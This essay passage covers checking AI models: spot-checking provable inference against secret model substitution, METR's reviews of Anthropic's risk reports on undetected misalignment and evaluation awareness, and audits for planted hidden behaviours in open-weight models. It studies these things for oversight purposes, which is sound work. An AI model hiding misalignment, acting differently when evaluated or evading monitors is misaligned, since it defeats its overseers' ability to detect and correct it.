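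Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that provable inference takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as ordinary inference. A service is unlikely to prove every answer with that overhead, but spot checks might be practical. Suppose a service secretly uses a cheaper model for 5 per cent of its answers, and customers can demand proofs for answers they pick at random afterwards. The chance that 60 such checks all miss the substitution is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. Those 60 proofs would take as much computing as roughly 4,200 to 5,700 ordinary answers.

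A proof that an answer came from particular weights also doesn't cover the rest of the service. The provider could still add hidden standing instructions or, as DeepSeek's official app does, filter the answer afterwards. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover all the text that entered the model and the exact text the customer received. Even then, it would show only which file produced the answer, and someone would still have to judge the model's values.

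### What reviewers found with private evidence

More access to a developer's records doesn't necessarily settle the matter. Anthropic has the weights, data and training history of its models, yet its *Risk Report* (August 2026) still argues in terms of likelihood, for example that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". The report supports this claim with experience of earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of the finished ones. It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

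METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, reviewed the internal version of that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

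Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who had read only the public version would have been too reassured.

The review only partly tests what private access can achieve. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's report, without the deeper access Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. So the review shows that a developer's own written account was not enough. Reviewers who could inspect the training run might have become more or less confident.

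METR's main reason for reassurance, that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, also doesn't help someone who wants a model that shares their values, because a weak model could still slant a newsletter every week. In a review of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without major incidents. Users of open-weight models can't rely on that kind of evidence. Anthropic can monitor much of the use of its model, but nobody collects the incidents from thousands of private copies of Qwen.

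### Relying on other people's audits

Most users will never train a probe or question a model 300,000 times, so they have to rely on someone else's audit. Many of the available audits come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Hirundo and Interpretic evaluated their own repairs, and Cohere competes with the company whose model it criticised. Their findings may still be correct, but a user without the time or skill to repeat the work has little besides the auditor's reputation to judge them by.

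In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to judge the difficult scientific questions themselves, though she accepts that readers must still trust evaluators not to lie. Publishing this evidence would also make it easier to tell good evaluators from poor or overly friendly ones. She admits that her own team's investigation of an incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, described its method but did not include its prompts or code.

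Developers' secrets often prevent this kind of openness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. However, it notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on the points where another evaluator might have disagreed.

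An auditor of an open-weight model can avoid this problem, because the weights are public, by publishing every prompt, every answer and the name of the weights file. A user who doesn't share the auditor's values can then regrade a sample of the answers.

Supporters of open release argue that many independent examiners make up for each one's limits. There is some evidence for this, since an academic team found the relapse in R1 1776 that Perplexity's own tests had missed. A simple calculation also seems to support the argument. AuditBench's agent identified the planted behaviour in 22.2 per cent of its runs on the hardest models. If ten auditors each had that chance independently, at least one would succeed about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.778¹⁰).

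Auditors aren't independent if they use the same tools and look for the same things. AuditBench's agent almost never identified one model's behaviour by chat alone but usually did with an activation oracle, so a second method can reveal more than repeating the first a dozen times. Much of the outside work on Chinese models concerns political censorship, and far fewer people check how these models treat tenants and landlords, for example.

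More examiners also produce more false alarms. If ten auditors each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a sound model, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. With open weights, others can test a reported fault themselves and discard it if they can't reproduce it. Checking a report of no faults is harder, because they would have to repeat the search and then look in places the first auditor didn't.
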